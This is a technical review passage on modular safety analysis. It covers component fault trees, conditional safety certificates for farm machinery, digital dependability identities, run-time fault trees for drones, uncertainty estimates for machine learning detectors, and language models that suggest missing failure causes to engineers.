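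Höfig and colleagues also expected teamwork to benefit. If the team responsible for the processing unit finds that a wrong signal from the interface would produce a wrong picture, it asks the interface team what could cause such a signal. The interface team then has to answer a question it may never have considered. Such exchanges could uncover design errors that a single analyst would miss, although Höfig and colleagues do not report an error found this way.

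They were more cautious about reuse. A component fault tree from an earlier project is a good starting point and preserves what engineers have learned about the component, but using it without considering the new environment can be very risky. IESE's developers had a similar experience with safeTbox, finding it difficult to write a fault tree general enough to reuse. Reused trees also often looked incomplete and were hard to understand.

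The generated ordinary fault trees were still hard to read, which complicates certification. Ansys's program does the same conversion and labels each event with the path of components that leads to it. The labels help readers find the event in the original model but do not simplify the tree.

The case studies contain no measurements of time saved or errors avoided. Höfig and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to prove one modelling technique better than another, and they planned further studies to get empirical results.

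### Experiments with engineers and students

A controlled experiment had already compared the two methods five years earlier. *Experimental comparison of two safety analysis methods and its replication* (Jung, Höfig et al., 2013) reports an experiment with seven doctoral researchers and its replication with eleven industry experts. Every participant used both methods, which reduces the influence of differences in skill. *A controlled experiment on component fault trees* (Jung, Jedlitschka et al., 2013) reports on 18 participants from academia and industry who worked on avionics tasks. These are apparently the same people, so the two papers should count as one body of evidence.

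The number of correct and incorrect solutions did not differ significantly between the methods, but the participants rated component fault trees significantly higher for clarity, maintainability and consistency with the design model. With 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in correctness. The ratings are also limited evidence, since an engineer can find a diagram clear and still overlook an error in it. The research team included Höfig and Domis, who had helped to develop the method.

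Later papers have relied heavily on these ratings, although the experiment's finding on maintainability was the participants' opinion. In the ALFRED paper, Höfig and colleagues cite the experiment when they write that users can observe better maintainability. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains to analyze complex, software-controlled systems* (2021) presents the same benefit as an observation from industrial practice.

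Four researchers, two of whom worked at Siemens, ran a second experiment in a seminar at the University of Magdeburg in 2018. After a three-hour lecture, 13 computer science students analysed an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The car had two redundant radar sensors. The hazards were failing to brake for an obstacle and braking suddenly for no reason. Two groups used component fault trees and one used an ordinary fault tree. They worked in three rounds and exchanged models between rounds.

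On a scale from 1 to 5, the students rated the usefulness of component fault trees for this process at 3.65 on average, compared with 3.33 for ordinary fault trees. The difference was not significant (z = 0.52, with 1.96 needed). In the exchange, groups that used component fault trees passed on only the control unit, which fitted on one sheet of paper, while the other group had to pass on its whole tree, which took four sheets.

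Only one of the three groups correctly described how failures spread. It used component fault trees and was the least experienced. The group with the ordinary fault tree drew a redundant branch, got the effect of a motor control failure wrong and never finished the second hazard. The other group with component fault trees modelled one of the two radars as a single point of failure, although the car could still brake using the other radar.

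A group's confidence was a poor indicator of the quality of its model. The group with the correct model initially rated its confidence that it had found all the failure combinations at only 2 out of 5. It raised the rating to 3.5 after seeing part of the model from the group that had misjudged the radars.

The researchers attributed the radar error to the method, because a component fault tree directs attention to one part at a time, while an ordinary fault tree forces the analyst to keep the whole system in view. They warned that analysts using component fault trees can lose sight of common cause failures and interactions between components. This objection is plausible, but the experiment provides little support for it. The evidence is one error in one group of students, and the third group also made errors with an ordinary fault tree. The radar error also made the system look less safe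 than it was, whereas overlooking a common cause makes a system look safer than it is. If each radar fails with probability 0.01, treating one of them as critical raises the calculated probability of losing the radar function from 0.0001 to 0.01.

Tools can help with part of the problem. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains to analyze complex, software-controlled systems* describes two identical processors that share a power supply, which the engineer draws as a separate component connected to both. ALFRED treats hardware without ports the same way. safeTbox can also calculate common cause failures for selected copies of a component, so an engineer can specify that two of three sensors share a weakness while the third comes from another supplier.

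All of these functions start from a dependency that someone has already recognised. A team that divides the analysis by component therefore needs to assign someone to search the whole system for shared causes.

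## Safety checks at run time and systems with machine learning, 2010 to 2026

The methods described so far require engineers to know the whole system before anyone uses it, which is impossible for some farm machinery. A round baler picks up rows of cut hay and presses them into bales. Some balers also control the tractor that pulls them, setting its speed and steering angle and stopping it when a bale is full. The tractor, the baler, the display in the cab and the scanner that measures the hay may come from four different manufacturers. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) explains that there are too many combinations to analyse in advance. The products then on the market worked only for particular pairs of tractor and implement that the manufacturers had examined together.

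Safety standards do not allow for such combinations. Trapp (2015) points out in *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* that the standards require a complete specification before the safety assessment, including the modes of operation of every system involved. A car manufacturer can provide one because it decides which parts go into the car, but nobody has that role when machines from different companies connect in a field.

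Trapp's answer was to have people do most of the safety work and leave only the last step to run time. A machine could in principle also revise its own fault trees, or even its own hazard analysis. This would let it adapt more freely, but Trapp expected safety authorities to be less willing to accept it. That expectation was a judgement, since nobody had practical experience with such machines.

### Conditional safety certificates

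Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE introduced the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, in *Conditional safety certificates in open systems* (2010). While an ordinary certificate confirms that a system is safe under one fixed set of conditions, a ConSert lists several safety guarantees in order of strength, each with its own conditions. Experts check every guarantee and its conditions before the product reaches the market, and during operation the machine only determines which guarantee applies.

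A condition can be a demand, which another system has to meet with its own guarantee. It can also be run-time evidence, which is any check with a yes-or-no result, such as a self-test or a temperature measurement.

Guarantees and demands both refer to the failure modes of a service. For example, a tractor that accepts acceleration commands from a baler could demand that no command differs from the correct value by more than 0.5 m/s². The demand also includes an integrity level, which is how confident the engineers need to be that the baler will keep to this limit. The agricultural standard ISO 25119 labels the levels with letters, and d is stricter than c. When the machines connect, a program checks whether the baler's guarantee covers the same service and failure mode and is at least as strict as the tractor's demand. The comparison is simple, but it works only if the industry first agrees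 on a standard list of services and failure modes for all manufacturers to use.

Trapp reproduces part of a certificate for a round baler. Its strongest guarantee has the form

G = I ∧ (A ∨ (D₁ ∧ D₂ ∧ D₃ ∧ R))

The invariant I is a condition for every guarantee except the weakest. It holds if both machines comply with the ISOBUS standard for connecting tractors and implements, the baler passes its self-test, and a further test confirms that the two machines can work together. The demands D₁, D₂ and D₃ concern steering, speed and the power take-off, the shaft through which the tractor drives the baler. R is evidence that the function preventing operation at a standstill is working. A is an alternative set of conditions, which the example does not specify.

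If G is true, the baler guarantees level c in general and level d for one especially dangerous failure, setting the tractor in motion from a standstill. If the tractor meets the demands for steering and speed but offers too low a level for the power take-off, D₃ is false and G depends on A. If A is also false, the program tries the next guarantee on the list. If none holds, only a default guarantee with no integrity level remains, and the farmer must not use the automation where safety depends on it.

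The tractor's guarantees may in turn depend on a satellite receiver or some other device. The calculation therefore starts with the devices that depend on no others and works upwards. The machines repeat it whenever the combination changes. If the standstill function breaks down during work, R becomes false, the baler's guarantee may drop to a lower level, and the system can restrict its functions or switch to a safe state.

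Several levels of guarantee are useful because the same failure is more dangerous in some places than in others. Schneider and colleagues assign level d to unintended starting near houses, where they assume bystanders are present for 1 to 10 per cent of the operating time. In remote fields they assume 0.1 to 1 per cent, and level c is enough. A baler that checks its position could therefore offer full automation in a remote field even if it can guarantee only level c, provided the position check is itself safe.

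Redundant services need an additional check, for the same reason that the steam boiler's two valves did. A baler, for example, may get the tractor's speed from two services and rely on their independence. Each device stores a table of what its services depend on. The program follows these tables from device to device, lists everything that each speed reading depends on, and compares the lists. If the same satellite receiver appears in both, the services are not independent and the check fails. The check searches for common causes in a system that nobody has analysed as a whole, but it finds only the dependencies that manufacturers entered in the tables.

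*Engineering conditional safety certificates for open adaptive systems* (2013) reports a feasibility study in an agricultural industry project. Such a study can show that engineers are able to write these certificates, but not that the certificates prevent accidents.

### What ConSerts share with component fault trees

A ConSert and a component fault tree each describe one part of a system and connect to other parts only through an interface. Both use Boolean gates, and programs can evaluate both with binary decision diagrams. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the introduction to an online book on ConSerts, describes ConSert logic as "boolean success trees".

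A component fault tree shows what follows if the tractor's steering fails and can give a probability for it, while a ConSert shows whether the baler may rely on the steering at all. Their logic can look similar. If a guarantee requires two demands to be met, G = D₁ ∧ D₂, then the guarantee is missing when ¬D₁ ∨ ¬D₂, which resembles an OR gate in a fault tree. But if D₁ is the demand on the tractor's steering, ¬D₁ means only that the tractor offers no sufficient guarantee for the steering, which may still work perfectly.

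There is little evidence that one method grew out of the other. Schneider and colleagues mention component fault trees only as earlier work on modular safety analysis. Fraunhofer IESE's *Digital Dependability Identity*, a page from the same online book, places ConSerts "in parallel to CFT or FMEA" and adds that their integration is incomplete. The methods share a principle and an author, Trapp, who had worked with Domis on fault trees for design components.

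Trapp's proposal for safety analysis at run time is closer to the component fault tree. When one machine in a group replaces another, a program exchanges the corresponding part of a modular fault tree and recalculates the minimal cut sets. To let the program interpret them without an expert, Trapp distinguishes basic events that are primary faults from those that are losses of a countermeasure. If a cut set contains only a primary fault, no countermeasure prevents that fault from causing the hazard. The program can also check whether a countermeasure suits the failure. A watchdog timer, for example, can detect a late signal but not a wrong value.

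### Safety information that travels with the component

A ConSert gives other machines a system's guarantees but not the reasons behind them. Schneider and colleagues regard ConSerts as an early, incomplete form of a digital dependability identity (DDI), which they define as a machine-readable package containing the safety requirements of a component or system, the argument that it meets them, and the supporting evidence. The manufacturer issues the package with the product and keeps it up to date.

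The EU project DEIS developed the idea further. Its partners included Fraunhofer IESE, Siemens and the universities of Hull and York, so it brought together researchers on component fault trees and those behind HiP-HOPS. Armengaud, Macher and colleagues (2017), in *DEIS*, write that a DDI may contain fault trees, state automata or Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other). They also name HiP-HOPS and C2FTs, the integrated form of component fault trees, as techniques for finding out how a design change affects components from different suppliers, though the DDI does not depend on component fault trees.

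Suppliers use different programs, so the project created a common data format, the Open Dependability Exchange metamodel. The DEIS project's *Engineering Framework for the Generation and Integration of Digital Dependability Identities* describes the second version. The format links failure models to systems and functions, and individual failures to their ports. In the steam boiler's controller, for example, a missing command would be a failure at an output port, and a hardware fault would be a failure of internal origin. An element called Gate joins causes. A gate also counts as a cause, so gates can feed other gates to form a whole tree. A common cause failure has its own marker and a list of the failures it triggers. The format also treats a security violation as a kind of failure, so one tree can include both a defective sensor and a hacked one.

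The project planned translations from several programs, including HiP-HOPS and safeTbox. According to *Open Dependability Exchange Metamodel* (2023), the format also covers the system's architecture, hazards and safety requirements.

One of the project's test cases was the European Train Control System, for which different companies often supply the equipment on the train and beside the track. A supplier can choose which parts of its package to publish but, as in the boiler example, it has to disclose any cause that two of the published failures share.

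### Fault trees on board a drone

The EU project SESAME (2021 to 2023) turned these packages into programs that run during operation. Researchers from Hull, Cyprus and Fraunhofer IESE built an early version, *SafeDrones* (Aslansefat, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2022), which recalculates a drone's fault tree in flight.

SafeDrones replaces some of the tree's basic events with "complex basic events", small models that use current sensor readings instead of a fixed probability. The battery has a Markov chain with four charge levels, and its starting state depends on the measured charge. If a motor fails, the calculation for the propulsion system continues from the state with one motor missing. For the processor, a temperature formula adjusts the mean time to failure:

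MTTF = MTTFᵣ / AF, where AF = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/Tᵣ − 1/Tₐ)]

Tᵣ and Tₐ are the reference and actual temperatures in kelvin, MTTFᵣ is the mean time to failure at the reference temperature, Eₐ is the activation energy and k is Boltzmann's constant. Aslansefat and colleagues use an MTTFᵣ of 1,000 hours at 29 °C and an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts. If the processor heats to 80 °C, AF is about 5.3 and the mean time to failure falls to 189 hours.

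They tried the program on a four-rotor drone that looks for electricity poles, a mission that takes 750 seconds if nothing goes wrong. Without faults, the calculated probability of failure stayed below the chosen limit of 0.9. In a second run, they simulated a battery fault after 250 seconds, which cut the charge from 80 to 40 per cent, and an overheating processor after 400 seconds. The calculated probability passed 0.9 after 500 seconds, which triggered an emergency landing.

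The demonstration shows that a drone can update a fault tree every second and act on the result, but not that the calculated probabilities are right. The paper gives the mission's length as 750 seconds in one place and about 800 hours in another. In 750 seconds, even the overheated processor in the example above would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. If the probability of failure on this flight really were 0.9, landing at that point would be far too late. Aslansefat and colleagues leave the choice of limit to safety experts and assume that the sensors never give a false alarm or miss a fault.

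SafeDrones does not use component fault trees. Its complex basic events come from earlier research on HiP-HOPS.

*Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) later connected the fault tree to ConSerts in a demonstration with three drones that search for people after a disaster. SafeDrones rates each drone's reliability as high, medium or low, and other programs estimate the accuracy of its positioning. The drone's ConSert uses these results to determine whether the drone can take over extra work, continue as planned, wait in the air, return to base or make an emergency landing. Another ConSert, for the whole mission, determines whether the remaining drones can finish the search.

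In the test, one drone's battery again dropped from 80 to 40 per cent after 250 seconds. Without the new programs, the drone returned to base for a replacement. With them, it flew on until the calculated probability of failure reached 0.9, and by then it had finished its task, at about 510 seconds. Availability was 91 per cent with the programs and 80 per cent without them. Availability measures how much of the time the drone can work, but Nikolaou and colleagues present the increase as an improvement in safety. The drone achieved it by flying on with a damaged battery, which does not make it safer, though the risk may be worth taking when lives depend on the search.

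### When nothing is broken

Batteries, motors and processors fail when something breaks, wears out or overheats. But the program that detects people in the camera image can miss someone, such as a person lying in the shade, even when every part of the drone works as designed. The program is a machine learning model trained on example images, so no faulty line of code causes the miss.

An engineer can still draw "person missed" as a basic event and give it the error rate from a test. But that rate is an average over the test images, and it may be far too low for the scene in front of the camera. Redundancy is also less effective when detectors tend to miss the same people. Suppose, for illustration, that two detectors each miss 1 per cent of people. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.01 per cent of people, but if half of each detector's misses coincide with the other's, both miss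 0.5 per cent, fifty times as many.

The errors can coincide even if the detectors have nothing in common but the weather. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is fog 10 per cent of the time, and that each detector misses 9.1 per cent of people in fog and 0.1 per cent otherwise. The average is still 1 per cent. If the detectors err independently of each other in any given weather, the probability that both miss a person is

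0.1 × 0.091² + 0.9 × 0.001² = 0.00083

This is 0.083 per cent, eight times what multiplying the averages gives. Fog affects both detectors, like the shared power supply in the earlier examples, so an engineer can draw it as a separate cause connected to both. But two models trained on similar images may also share a weakness that nobody has identified.

SESAME's programs are designed to detect unfamiliar conditions during the flight. One of them, SafeML, compares a series of recent camera images with the training images and lowers its confidence as the statistical difference grows. Nikolaou and colleagues report that the combined uncertainty exceeded their limit of 90 per cent when the drone was at a high altitude. After the drone descended, the uncertainty fell to about 75 per cent and the detection accuracy reached 99.8 per cent. Given that accuracy, the 75 per cent cannot be the detector's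 probability of error, so the uncertainty is a warning signal and an engineer could not enter it in a fault tree as a probability.

Michael Kläs and Lena Sembach of Fraunhofer IESE proposed uncertainty wrappers in 2019 to estimate how likely a machine learning model is to be wrong on each input. The wrapper leaves the model unchanged. A decision tree sorts situations into groups with similar error rates, using factors that affect the model's accuracy, such as rain or darkness. The developers then count the model's errors in each group on separate test data and use a cautious upper estimate of the error rate. A second part of the wrapper estimates how likely it is that the model is operating outside its intended conditions.

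Such an estimate could replace the fixed probability of a basic event, or serve as run-time evidence in a ConSert if the condition is, for example, an error probability below 1 per cent. Its precision depends on the amount of test data. If a detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 images from one group, the upper limit of its error rate at 95 per cent confidence is still about 0.1 per cent. Showing a rate below one in a million at the same confidence would take about three million images from that group without a mistake. Using two wrappers also does not solve the problem of redundant detectors, because multiplying the two estimates assumes that the detectors share no further weakness within a group.

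An error's importance also depends on the situation. SINADRA, a method for dynamic risk assessment by Jan Reich of Fraunhofer IESE and Trapp, uses a Bayesian network to estimate the current risk from the circumstances. In the search-and-rescue system, it estimates how serious it would be if the detector had missed someone in the area just searched. If the detector is uncertain and the risk is high, the drone searches the area again at once. If the risk is low, it moves on. Nikolaou and colleagues do not measure how much this risk estimate contributes to the result, and the network can only account for the risk factors its developers included.

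### AI as the analyst's assistant

AI can also help analysts. Fraunhofer IESE is working on AI support for hazard and threat analysis. Shentu and Trapp, of the Technical University of Munich and Fraunhofer IKS, a sister institute in Munich, propose using a language model to suggest causes that may be missing from an analysis, while a person stays in charge.

A language model has processed descriptions of many other systems and their failures, so it might suggest a shared cause that the engineers have overlooked. An engineer can reject a bad suggestion in a minute, whereas a missing cause may go unnoticed until an accident. However, a long list of suggestions may look complete and lead the engineer to stop searching. Researchers could test for this by removing known causes from finished fault trees and counting how many of those causes engineers find with and without the model's help.
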